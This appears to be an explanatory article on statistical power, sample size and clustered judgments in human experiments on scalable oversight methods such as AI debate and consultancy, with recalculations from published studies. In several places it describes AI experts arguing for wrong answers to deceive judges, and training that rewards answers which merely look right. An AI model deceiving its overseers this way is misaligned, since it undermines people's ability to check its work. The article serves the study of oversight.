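# Statistical power and sample size in human studies of scalable oversight

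## How human studies of oversight are run, and what statistical power is

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than the people in charge of them. Developers steer language models largely through human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works when people can tell good answers from bad ones, but otherwise training rewards answers that only look right. Several proposed remedies use AI systems to help the person judging. The best known is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks one.

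Researchers test scalable oversight methods on people, usually by comparing how often judges pick the correct answer with and without the method. Human judges are slow and expensive, and many of the experiments are small. Statistical power is the probability that a study yields a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size is real. A study with low power will usually miss a real benefit, and its results will then look much like those for a method that does nothing.

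### Why test on people, and how to know who is right

Irving and Askell (2019) argued for human experiments in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that debate amplifies the judge's abilities and biases. A judge who can follow reasoning they could not have produced, and can check the odd fact, may reach answers well beyond their unaided ability. A judge with strong confirmation bias may accept misleading evidence and reject the argument that exposes it, and a system trained to win would learn to supply such evidence. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on, and they thought only experiments could settle the matter. They proposed starting with people as the two debaters and the judge, because language models of the time could not debate in ordinary language.

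Such an experiment needs an answer key, which real oversight lacks. Irving and Askell therefore wanted questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not, each with a false answer plausible enough to defend. They also wanted debaters who know more than the judge, and at least a few facts that the judge can check. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a more general design of this kind, called *sandwiching*. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues formalised it and ran a first, simplified trial of it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022).

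In a sandwiching experiment, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who lack some crucial knowledge or skill, try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and clinicians check it afterwards. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in when overseeing a system stronger than any human. The experts provide a trustworthy judgment of whether the oversight worked, which nobody could provide for such a system.

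Most human studies simplify this further. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that already had answers, and later studies often keep the judge ignorant by withholding a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. General knowledge hardly helps with invented stories, and in 91% of the debates the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes this as a "blind judge" choosing between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

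In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) object that withholding a text from judges only limits what they can read, whereas future systems will probably also exceed people in reasoning and skill. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did not withhold a text. They asked lay judges about scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, and used a strong language model for the debating.

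### What happens in a session

A *debate* in the study by Michael and colleagues runs as follows. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and states a starting probability for each. Two debaters, each with one answer to defend, write opening statements without seeing the other's. A statement may run to 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotations from the story, and the interface highlights these so that the judge can trust them. The judge reads both statements, may put questions or comments to the debaters, revises the probabilities, and then either stops or continues for another round at a small cost. The judge's score is

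$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability on the correct answer and $t$ the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who ends at 90% on the correct answer after two continuations scores about −0.25. One who ends at 10% after the same two scores about −3.4. Honest reporting maximises the expected score, and confident mistakes are very costly.

In *consultancy*, a single expert replaces the two debaters and argues for one answer, which is assigned at random and is wrong half the time. The judge questions the expert until ready to decide. The expert may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge sees about the same amount of argument as in a debate. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the expert may be misleading the judge and nobody else is there to object. A judge who always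 accepted the consultant's answer would be right 50% of the time.

AI systems can play the experts in either format. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) fixed each transcript at three rounds and 900 words. Some judges questioned the models between rounds, while others just read the finished transcript. Every judge gave a confidence between 5% and 95%.

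*AI-assisted judging* has a looser format. In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants saw questions with two possible answers from contract law, evidence law, medicine or the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they first gave a probability unaided. Half of the participants then read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. All participants then questioned a chatbot freely and gave a revised probability. Each question took about seven minutes. The chatbot had no assigned side. Participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always, and its direct answers were correct on three of each participant's four questions. Participants are tempted to defer to the chatbot in this format, whereas a judge in consultancy has good reason to be suspicious from the start.

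All these kinds of studies record a choice and a confidence level, and usually some measure of effort such as minutes, rounds or words. Accuracy uses only the choice, which discards information, sometimes a lot of it. Recchia and colleagues, for example, collected probabilities but counted an answer as correct if the participant put more than 50% on it. In the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues, judges were right 74% of the time, but their average score of −1.24 was worse than the −1 they would have received by answering 50% at the start and ending the session.

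An accuracy figure also means little without a comparison. Michael and colleagues found an accuracy of 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. Bowman and colleagues compared people answering specialised exam questions with a chatbot (75%) and without one (57%). One of Recchia and colleagues' benchmarks was the model alone, which was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for the people using it. Carro and colleagues compared judges' opinions before and after a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

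The choice of comparison can decide whether a method appears to work. Kenton and colleagues, who used language models in place of human judges, found that debate beat consultancy on every task. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had mixed results against judges who answered the question themselves. They think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

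### Chance, error and power

Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, with judge accuracies of 84% and 74%. If the researchers had repeated the study with new questions, both accuracies would have differed somewhat by chance. The *standard error* measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy $p$ from $n$ independent judgments, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which gives about 3 percentage points for the debates and 4.5 for the consultancies. The standard error of the difference between two independent groups is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is about 5.4 points here.

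A *95% confidence interval* extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Here the interval runs from about 0 to about 21 points, so debate may have helped these judges a lot or hardly at all.

The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the method makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers fix a *significance level* beforehand, nearly always 0.05, and call a result statistically significant when the p-value falls below it. Michael and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.04. A result that is not statistically significant is called a *null result*, and it does not by itself show that the method has no effect.

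A *false positive* is a significant result where no real difference exists, and the significance level caps how often that happens. A *false negative* is a non-significant result where a real difference does exist. False negatives have no automatic cap, and their frequency depends on how large the true difference is, how many judgments the study has and how noisy those judgments are. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative, so a study with 80% power to detect a 10-point benefit would miss such a benefit one time in five.

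Power depends on the size of the effect and on the comparison being tested. Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 participants would give them 85% power to detect a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation) when testing whether assisted people beat the model alone. They also compared participants who read the two arguments with participants who did not. That is a different test, between two halves of the sample, so its power must be calculated separately.

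The same calculation, run in reverse, gives the *minimum detectable difference*, which is the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would detect with a chosen power, here 80%. With 154 debates, 96 consultancies and an accuracy of 74% in consultancy, it is roughly 14 points, more than the 10 points that Michael and colleagues observed. If the true advantage of debate in their setting is 10 points, an exact repeat of the study would reach significance only about half the time, so a failed repeat would be weak evidence against the original.

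### Ten judgments per condition

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a pilot with coding questions in which 8 of 10 judgments were correct under debate and all 10 were correct under consultancy. Debate therefore looks 20 percentage points worse.

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for counts this small, treats the totals of 20 judgments and 2 errors as fixed. If the protocol made no difference, the two errors were equally likely to fall on any of the 190 possible pairs of judgments. In 45 of those pairs both errors fall under debate, which is what happened, and in another 45 both fall under consultancy, which would be equally uneven. The p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance alone, is therefore 90/190, or about 0.47.

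The confidence interval is more informative. Newcombe's method, a common choice for small samples, gives an interval from debate being 51 points worse to debate being 11 points better. That range includes both a benefit of 10 points, as large as the one Michael and colleagues reported, and a loss of 50 points.

The study also had little chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With consultancy at 10 out of 10, debate would have had to score 5 out of 10 or lower for a p-value under 0.05. If the observed rates were the true ones, with consultancy judges always right and debate judges right 80% of the time, debate would score that low in only about 3% of such studies, which is the study's power. For 80% power, the true accuracy under debate would have to be about 42%, which is worse than a coin toss. These calculations treat the 20 judgments as independent.

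### How many people, and which

Irving and Askell wrote that a usable task needs enough questions, judges and debaters "to achieve statistical significance", and they warned that testing many variants of debate would make this harder. They did not give a sample size for an experiment. Their figure of thousands to tens of thousands of people refers to the human data that might eventually be needed to train an advanced system.

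Irving and Askell said that debaters should be experts in some field, which could be law or physics but also a sport or a hobby, and that the judge should be a layperson. The debaters also need practice, above all at lying, because otherwise honesty might win only because the liars were clumsy. Irving and Askell left open whether a judge picked at random would do, and suggested that researchers might find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur forecasters who consistently outperform their peers. They wanted social scientists to design the experiments, since most AI safety researchers lacked the training.

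Later studies have varied widely in whom they recruited and how many. Michael and colleagues used 19 people, mostly from a university debate team, as both debaters and judges. Khan and colleagues trained 30 paid annotators and kept 21. Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks and excluded one from each analysis for doing too well unaided to count as a non-expert. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used an online recruitment platform to find judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants across five experiments, and each participant judged once.

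Irving and Askell worried mainly about false positives, experiments that would endorse an oversight method that does not work. They welcomed negative results, which they argued would leave more time to switch to another method and might be easier to believe than positive ones, because alignment should only get harder as systems grow more capable. That argument requires a study that would probably have shown a benefit if there were one. Ten judgments per condition are too few for this, and 100 may be too few as well, depending on how large a benefit one hopes to find.

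## How many judgments a difference in accuracy requires

Before a study, researchers can calculate how many judgments they need in each condition from the two accuracies they expect, the significance level and the power they want. The standard calculation assumes that all judgments are independent and that both conditions get the same number.

### The formula

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the true accuracies in the two conditions, and $n$ the number of judgments in each. A single judgment has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is largest at an accuracy of 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict, and falls to zero at 100%. With equal groups, the standard error of the difference is

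$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

If researchers repeated the study many times, the observed differences would roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the true difference. If the true difference were zero, 5% of the observed differences would be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. An observed difference therefore has to be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 0.05 level.

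Suppose now that the method does help. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the repeats would fall short of the threshold and the power would be 50%. For 80% power, only a fifth of them may fall short. A fifth of a normal curve lies more than 0.84 standard errors below its centre, so the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

$$|p_1-p_2| = (1.96+0.84)\times SE.$$

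Squaring both sides and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

In the human studies of Michael and colleagues, accuracy was 74% with consultancy and 84% with debate. The two variances are 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924 and 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344, which add up to 0.3268. Multiplying by 2.8² = 7.84 and dividing by 0.10² = 0.01 gives 256.2, so a study needs 257 judgments per condition to detect this difference. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a variant that uses the average of the two accuracies for the significance threshold, because they are equal under the null hypothesis. With this variant, the study needs about 260 judgments per condition.

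The same calculation for other differences, with the baseline kept at 74%, gives these numbers:

| True difference | Accuracies | Judgments per condition | Judgments in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 74% and 79% | 1,124 | 2,248 |
| 10 points | 74% and 84% | 257 | 514 |
| 15 points | 74% and 89% | 102 | 204 |
| 20 points | 74% and 94% | 49 | 98 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample, as Hickey and colleagues point out, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Here the factor is somewhat larger (4.4 from 10 points to 5, and 5.2 from 20 points to 10) because the smaller differences also involve accuracies further from 100%, where judgments vary more. The bottom row is the least exact because 49 judgments at 94% accuracy would include only about three errors, too few for the normal curve to fit well. Fisher's exact test would need closer to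 60 judgments per condition.

Using 80% power is a convention. Lakens, in *Sample Size Justification*, traces it to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who considered a false positive about four times as serious as a false negative. Cohen therefore accepted a 20% risk of a false negative alongside a 5% risk of a false positive, but he hoped researchers would ignore his value if they had a reason to choose another. At 90% power, the 10-point comparison needs 344 judgments per condition instead of 257.

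Very small samples are enough only for very large differences. *Characterization of the gut microbiome in Alzheimer disease and mild cognitive impairment*, a study of older adults in Uganda, applied the same formula to expected proportions of 70% and 20% and got a sample size of 12 people per group. When a judge chooses between two answers, a 50-point benefit would mean going from 50% accuracy, the level expected from guessing, to 100%.

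### Ceilings and floors

Guessing yields 50% accuracy in such studies, and the highest achievable accuracy is usually below 100% because some answer keys contain mistakes and some questions have no clear answer. Michael and colleagues asked debaters after each session how correct the official answer was. Debaters called it ambiguous 10% of the time and leaned towards calling it wrong another 3%. The researchers estimated from this that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, though they add that the real ceiling may be higher, since debaters could sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind.

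That ceiling is only 42.5 points above guessing, and consultancy, at 74%, is already 24 points above guessing. Even a flawless debate protocol could therefore beat consultancy by no more than 18.5 points. A method that removes half of the avoidable errors would raise accuracy from 50% to about 71% if the comparison condition were guessing, and a study would need 79 judgments per condition to detect the difference. If the comparison condition were consultancy, the same proportional improvement would raise accuracy from 74% to about 83%, and the study would need 305 judgments per condition. A strong comparison condition is more informative, but in this example it requires almost four times as many judgments.

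Judgments vary less when accuracy is near 100%, so a gain of a given size takes fewer judgments to detect. Detecting a 10-point gain takes 385 judgments per condition from a baseline of 50%, but 138 from a baseline of 85%. However, a high baseline also leaves less room for improvement, which usually matters more.

Bad questions also shrink the measured difference in accuracy. Suppose the 92.5% ceiling arises because even well-informed judges are right only half the time on 15% of the questions. Overall accuracies of 74% and 84% would then correspond to about 78% and 90% on the sound questions. A study using only those questions would need 148 judgments per condition instead of 257. Checking the answer key may therefore be cheaper than recruiting more judges.

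A floor effect can also hide a difference between methods. If the questions are too hard, or the experts' arguments too poor to help, judges will guess in both conditions and both accuracies will be close to 50%, even if the methods would differ a great deal on easier material.

### The 413 sessions of Michael and colleagues

Michael and colleagues drew their questions from a collection called QuALITY. They used only hard questions, which most annotators got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and all annotators got right with unlimited time. They dropped any that a sentence or two of the story was enough to answer. Each question came with four answers, and they kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

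The 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the New York University debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with six years of training in Jewish legal reasoning. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, to keep information from carrying over between sessions. The participants completed 413 sessions in four conditions between February and August 2023. The judges were human in all four conditions, while the experts were human in two and the language model GPT-4 in the other two.

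| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

The difference between the two human conditions, the main comparison, was only narrowly significant, with a p-value of 0.04. The published percentages fit 130 correct judgments in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies, and a two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of 0.043. If one more debate had ended in a wrong judgment, the p-value would have been 0.059 and the difference would not have been significant.

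Michael and colleagues had 250 sessions, split unequally between conditions, which gave about as much statistical power as an equal split with 118 per condition. A 10-point difference requires 257 per condition, and their chance of detecting a true difference of that size was about 46%. They treated the sessions as independent, while conceding that this was not strictly true. The paper contains no power analysis, so these numbers are calculated from its published figures.

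Additional consultancies would have increased the study's power more than additional debates, because consultancies were the smaller group. With only 96 of them, the power to detect a 10-point difference in accuracy would have been about 61% even with an unlimited number of debates.

The same 250 sessions were more than enough to detect a difference in the number of rounds, because that difference was large relative to the variation within each format. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0 (p < 0.0001).

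Collecting more sessions in the same order would have made the estimate of debate's advantage more precise without removing the bias that the order may have introduced. The team began the consultancies only in June and added the AI debaters in July, while the set of participants kept changing. When regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced at human debates but still learning how to handle consultancy, so some of debate's advantage may reflect practice.

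### "No difference" with AI debaters

With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues write in their introduction that they "find no difference between debate and consultancy" in this setting. In their results section, they write more accurately that they did not detect a significant difference.

The paper does not give a confidence interval for this difference, but its figures are enough to compute one. The standard error is

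$$\sqrt{\frac{0.78\times0.22}{87}+\frac{0.80\times0.20}{76}} \approx 0.064,$$

or 6.4 points. The observed difference is −2 points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give an interval from about −14.5 to +10.5. The data are therefore compatible with AI debate being much worse than AI consultancy, and also with a benefit of 10 points, as large as the one the same team reported for human debaters.

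The minimum detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors, or about 18 percentage points. It is closer to 15 points for an improvement on a true accuracy of 80%, because judgments vary less as accuracy approaches 100%. Both are larger than the 12.5-point gap between 80% and the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. If the 80% and 92.5% figures are right, the study would have had only about a 64% chance of a significant result even if debate had eliminated every avoidable error.

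Michael and colleagues have a different explanation, that GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human experts did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people. Judges rated its engagement with the opponent's arguments 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with only 74% when it argued for the correct one. An opponent who exposes lies adds little if the judge can already spot them. The researchers also acknowledge that they may not have worked hard enough on GPT-4's instructions.

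This is a plausible reason to expect a smaller benefit with these AI debaters, and it rests on the transcripts as well as on accuracy. The accuracies alone do not establish that the benefit is smaller. Debate's advantage was 10 points with human experts and −2 points with GPT-4, a gap of 12 points. That gap combines the uncertainty of all four conditions, so its standard error is 8.3 points and its 95% interval runs from about −4 to +28. One significant result and one null result do not show that the two effects differ. Detecting a 12-point gap with 80% power would have required about 359 sessions in each of the four conditions, more than 1,400 in all.

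Weak debaters and low power may both have contributed to the result. With GPT-4, debate may have had no benefit, or a small one that the study was unlikely to detect. Julian Michael recounts in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Khan and colleagues later found an advantage for debate under human judges when they used stronger AI debaters, which fits the idea that the debaters' skill matters.

### Power computed from the observed result

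*Observed* or *post-hoc power* is the power a study would have if the difference it observed were the true one. For the AI debaters, this is the chance that a study of this size would reach significance if debate were truly 2 points worse. That chance is about 6%, which after a null result may look like evidence that the study was too small.

In fact the 6% is only another way of writing the p-value, as Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed. Let $z$ be the size of the observed difference in standard errors. The p-value depends only on $z$. Observed power depends only on $z$ and the significance threshold:

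$$\text{observed power} \approx \Phi(z-1.96)+\Phi(-z-1.96),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal curve below $x$. Anyone who knows the p-value can look up the observed power without knowing anything else about the study. A p-value of 0.05 always gives about 50%, a p-value of 0.20 about 25%, and the AI debaters' 0.75 about 6%. In a comparison of this kind, a null result can never come with high observed power, so the calculation cannot separate studies that missed a real effect from studies of methods that do nothing.

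Using observed power to judge a null result even leads to the wrong conclusion. Suppose two studies of debate find no significant benefit, one with a p-value of 0.06 and the other with 0.75. The observed power is about 47% in the first and 6% in the second. Someone who trusts a null result more when power is high would conclude that the first study is better evidence against debate, although it came much closer to showing a benefit. Hoenig and Heisey call this the "power approach paradox".

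The 46% power calculated above for the human debaters needs the same caution. Such a study would detect a true difference of 10 points 46% of the time. But 10 points is also the difference the study observed, so the figure mostly restates a p-value close to 0.05 and should not count as additional evidence against the result. The study's actual power depends on the true difference, which is unknown. Across the confidence interval of about 0 to 21 points, power ranges from 5% to 99%.

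Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), a blog post on statistical practice in psychology, accepts the criticism of post-hoc power for a single null result but objects to a wider ban. Researchers often use the effect from an earlier study to plan the next one. An estimate too uncertain to reveal the power of the finished study is just as uncertain for planning a repeat of the same size. The objection is sound, but it is as much an argument against careless planning as for post-hoc power. A team that planned a new debate study around the 10-point difference reported by Michael and colleagues would rely on an estimate that could easily be twice the true value. The post also argues that power estimates become useful across many studies, where they can show that a literature contains more significant results than its sample sizes make credible.

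For a single study, Lakens recommends a *sensitivity power analysis*, which computes the power for a range of differences that are of interest for reasons other than the study's own result. For the two human conditions, with consultancy at 74%, the power is about 15% for a true difference of 5 points, 46% for 10 points and 83% for 15 points. The study was therefore likely to detect a very large advantage for debate but likely to miss a modest one, whatever difference it happened to observe.

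A confidence interval shows which effects the data rule out, which even a sensitivity analysis cannot do. Hoenig and Heisey warn against treating the minimum detectable difference as an upper limit on the true effect, and they recommend using the interval instead because it takes account of what the study observed. In their example, a study observes an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255, just short of significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so it includes an effect of 4 even though the study had about 97% power to detect one that large. For the AI debaters, the interval excludes a benefit of 15 points, which the study would have had only about 80% power to detect, but not one of 10 points.

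## Why judgments from the same judge or question are not independent

The figure of 257 judgments per condition holds only if the judgments are independent. In a real study, they might come from about 30 judges who answer eight or nine questions each. Some judges are more careful than others, so a judge's first few results partly predict the rest. A misleading question will also lead most of the judges who get it to the same mistake. Correlated judgments carry less information than independent ones, so researchers who treat them as independent will usually overestimate both the power of their study and the precision of its result.

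### Where the variation comes from

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, split each response in an experiment into an average, an effect of the condition and several sources of variation. For a study that compares debate with another protocol, a simplified version of their model is

$$Y_{ijk} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_k + J_i + J'_i c_k + Q_j + Q'_j c_k + e_{ijk}.$$

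Here $Y_{ijk}$ is 1 if judge $i$ answers question $j$ correctly under condition $k$, and 0 otherwise. The value of $c_k$ is +½ for debate and −½ for the other protocol, so $\beta_0$ is the overall accuracy and $\beta_1$ is the average benefit of debate.

Judges differ in skill ($J_i$), and questions differ in difficulty ($Q_j$). Judges also differ in how much debate helps them ($J'_i$), since someone who reads closely may gain more from hearing both sides than someone who skims. The benefit also varies between questions ($Q'_j$), and may be large when the wrong answer relies on a quotation taken out of context, because the opposing debater can supply the context. The residual $e_{ijk}$ covers everything else, such as lapses of attention, lucky guesses and a judge happening to know the subject of one question.

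The *intraclass correlation*, written $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between judges. Questions have their own intraclass correlation. At an accuracy of 74%, a single judgment has a variance of 0.1924. If $\rho$ is 0.05, differences between judges account for 5% of that variance, so the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If $\rho$ is 0.10, the standard deviation is about 14 points. Quite large differences in skill produce a small intraclass correlation because whether a single answer is right or wrong depends mostly on chance.

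### The design effect

Suppose each judge works under one condition only and answers $m$ questions, different from everyone else's. If a single judgment has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judgments by the same judge have correlation $\rho$, the variance of that judge's average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

If the judgments were independent, the variance of their mean would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*. Multiplying the sample size calculated for independent judgments by this factor gives the number of judgments a study needs.

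At 8 judgments per judge, the design effect is 1.35 for $\rho$ = 0.05 and 1.70 for $\rho$ = 0.10. The required sample per condition therefore rises from 257 judgments to 347 or 437, and from 33 judges to 44 or 55. If the researchers collected only 257 judgments per condition and analysed them correctly, their power would be about 67% or 57% instead of 80%. If they ignored the correlation in their analysis, their false positive rate would be about 9% or 13% instead of 5%.

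The next table shows how the required sample size per condition changes with the number of questions each judge answers, for a true difference of 74% versus 84%.

| Judgments per judge | Needed if $\rho$ = 0.05 | Needed if $\rho$ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 257 judgments, 257 judges | 257 judgments, 257 judges |
| 4 | 296 judgments, 74 judges | 335 judgments, 84 judges |
| 8 | 347 judgments, 44 judges | 437 judgments, 55 judges |
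| 20 | 502 judgments, 26 judges | 746 judgments, 38 judges |
| 50 | 887 judgments, 18 judges | 1,517 judgments, 31 judges |

Extra questions per judge bring rapidly diminishing returns. One judge's answers never carry more information than $1/\rho$ independent judgments, which is 20 or 10 in these examples. A study with fewer than 13 judges per condition (or 26 at the higher correlation) could not reach 80% power with any number of questions. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* contrasts social psychology, where many participants usually do a few trials each, with psychophysics, where a few participants do many, and concludes that adding people gives the greatest power.

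This formula is for studies that divide the judges between conditions. If each judge makes the same number of judgments under both conditions, a skilled judge raises the accuracy of both, and skill cancels out of the comparison. The only differences between judges that still affect the comparison are in how much the method helps each one, so the formula can greatly overstate the number of judgments needed.

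### Judges and questions are both samples

Researchers who test debate on 20 questions want to know whether it would help with other questions of the same kind. The psychologist Herbert Clark raised this problem in 1973 for experiments on language. Researchers typically averaged each participant's responses over a list of words and then tested whether the result would hold for new participants, which didn't show whether it would hold for new words. In simulations of such experiments, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that tests that accounted for the sampling of participants or words, but not both, could in extreme cases produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended.

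Judd, Westfall and Kenny brought the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), and proposed mixed models with *crossed random effects* as the remedy. Effects are random when the study's judges and questions represent larger populations. They are crossed when several judges answer the same questions, so each judgment belongs to both a judge and a question. A mixed model estimates the variation among judges and among questions together with the effect of the condition, but the software sometimes fails to find a stable solution when samples are small.

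The number of questions also limits power. Suppose each of $J$ judges per condition answers all $Q$ questions, and the same questions appear in both conditions. From the formulas of Judd and colleagues, the variance of the measured benefit is

$$\frac{2\sigma_J^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_{Q'}^2}{Q} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{JQ},$$

where $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance between judges within a condition, $\sigma_{Q'}^2$ the variance of the benefit across questions and $\sigma_e^2$ the residual variance. Adding judges shrinks the first and last terms but leaves the middle one unchanged. With few questions, power therefore levels off below 100% however many judges take part.

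Suppose debate helps by 10 points on average, but the benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. Debate would then lower accuracy on about three questions in ten. Even with an unlimited number of judges, power could not exceed these values:

| Questions | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 8 | 23% |
| 16 | 46% |
| 32 | 78% |
| 64 | 98% |

A debate experiment built on four detective stories would face an even lower limit if the benefit varied this much from story to story.

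Judd and colleagues write that many researchers do not expect this limit. They cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli (the items participants respond to, which in oversight studies are the questions). When participants and stimuli vary about equally, they recommend enlarging the smaller sample, since adding 10 questions to 10 will usually help far more than adding 10 judges to 300.

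A study can include more questions without giving each judge more work. If 30 judges all answer the same 15 questions, the study has 450 judgments on 15 questions. If the researchers split the judges into three groups of 10 and give each group a different set of 15 questions, the study still has 450 judgments, but on 45 questions. If every judge gets a different set, the study has 450 questions. For a fixed number of judgments, this last design has the most statistical power, provided that the researchers can find that many good questions.

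Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that this literature says little about how to choose stimuli and implicitly treats any set of them as a random sample. It argues that researchers should aim first for stimuli that work for the hypothesised reason, which also changes how many they need. The objection applies to oversight studies, whose questions usually come from one dataset after heavy filtering. A mixed model can show that a result would probably hold for more questions from the same filtered set, but not that it would hold for medical diagnosis or computer code. Researchers who want to generalise to similar questions still face the power limit, even if they choose their questions more carefully.

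### How much judges differ in practice

Few oversight studies publish an intraclass correlation. Michael and colleagues report that their two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and that the top half of judges were each right at least 90% of the time. If every judge had a true accuracy of 84%, two judges chosen in advance would have only about a 0.2% chance of getting all 36 debates right. But these two were singled out because they did best, and the best of many equally skilled judges will also look exceptional, so their perfect records are weaker evidence of skill than the 0.2% figure suggests.

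The team notes in a footnote that its sessions were not strictly independent, because it drew several questions from each story, held more than one debate on some questions, and had a different mix of participants in each condition. The team checks how much this matters in an appendix.

In one check, Michael and colleagues compared the variance of judges' correctness overall with the variance among debates on the same story or the same question. If the choice of story largely decided the outcome, debates on the same story would tend to end alike, and the variance within stories would be much lower than the overall variance. It was lower in only one comparison, human consultancies on the same story, at 0.19 against 0.20 overall. They found no clear evidence of a strong influence, but the check could easily have missed a moderate one. An intraclass correlation of 0.05 would produce about the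 same drop from 0.20 to 0.19, and the averages are based on fewer than three debates per story and fewer than two per question.

The other check is a mixed model with terms for each judge's general skill and for their skill in each condition. The difference between human debate and human consultancy remained significant, but the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.0487. The model has no term for questions or stories, so it corrects only for judgments that share a judge.

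Its estimates also give a rough idea of how much judges vary. The model works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Converted to accuracies, the estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of human debates, and one standard deviation below average in about 79%. For human consultancies, the figures are 86% and 60%. The intraclass correlations are roughly 0.02 for debate and 0.08 for consultancy, so 0.05 and 0.10 are reasonable values for planning. With only 19 participants, all these estimates are very uncertain. Still, a larger spread in consultancy is plausible, because a consultancy judge must get the evidence from a possibly dishonest expert without an opponent's help.

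Judges varied far more in consultancies with GPT-4, where the estimates imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.3. The 76 sessions in that condition therefore carried much less information than 76 independent judgments would have. As a result, the 95% interval for the AI debaters (−14.5 to +10.5 points) is probably too narrow.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* has a larger sample, but its sessions are also clustered. Its judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers selected 121 claims from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles. Judges gave an initial answer, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, and answered again. The language model GPT-4o played both the debaters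 and the consultant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The final difference in accuracy, about 10 points, was significant (p < 0.01). Among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19, debate's advantage was 15.2 points. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2).

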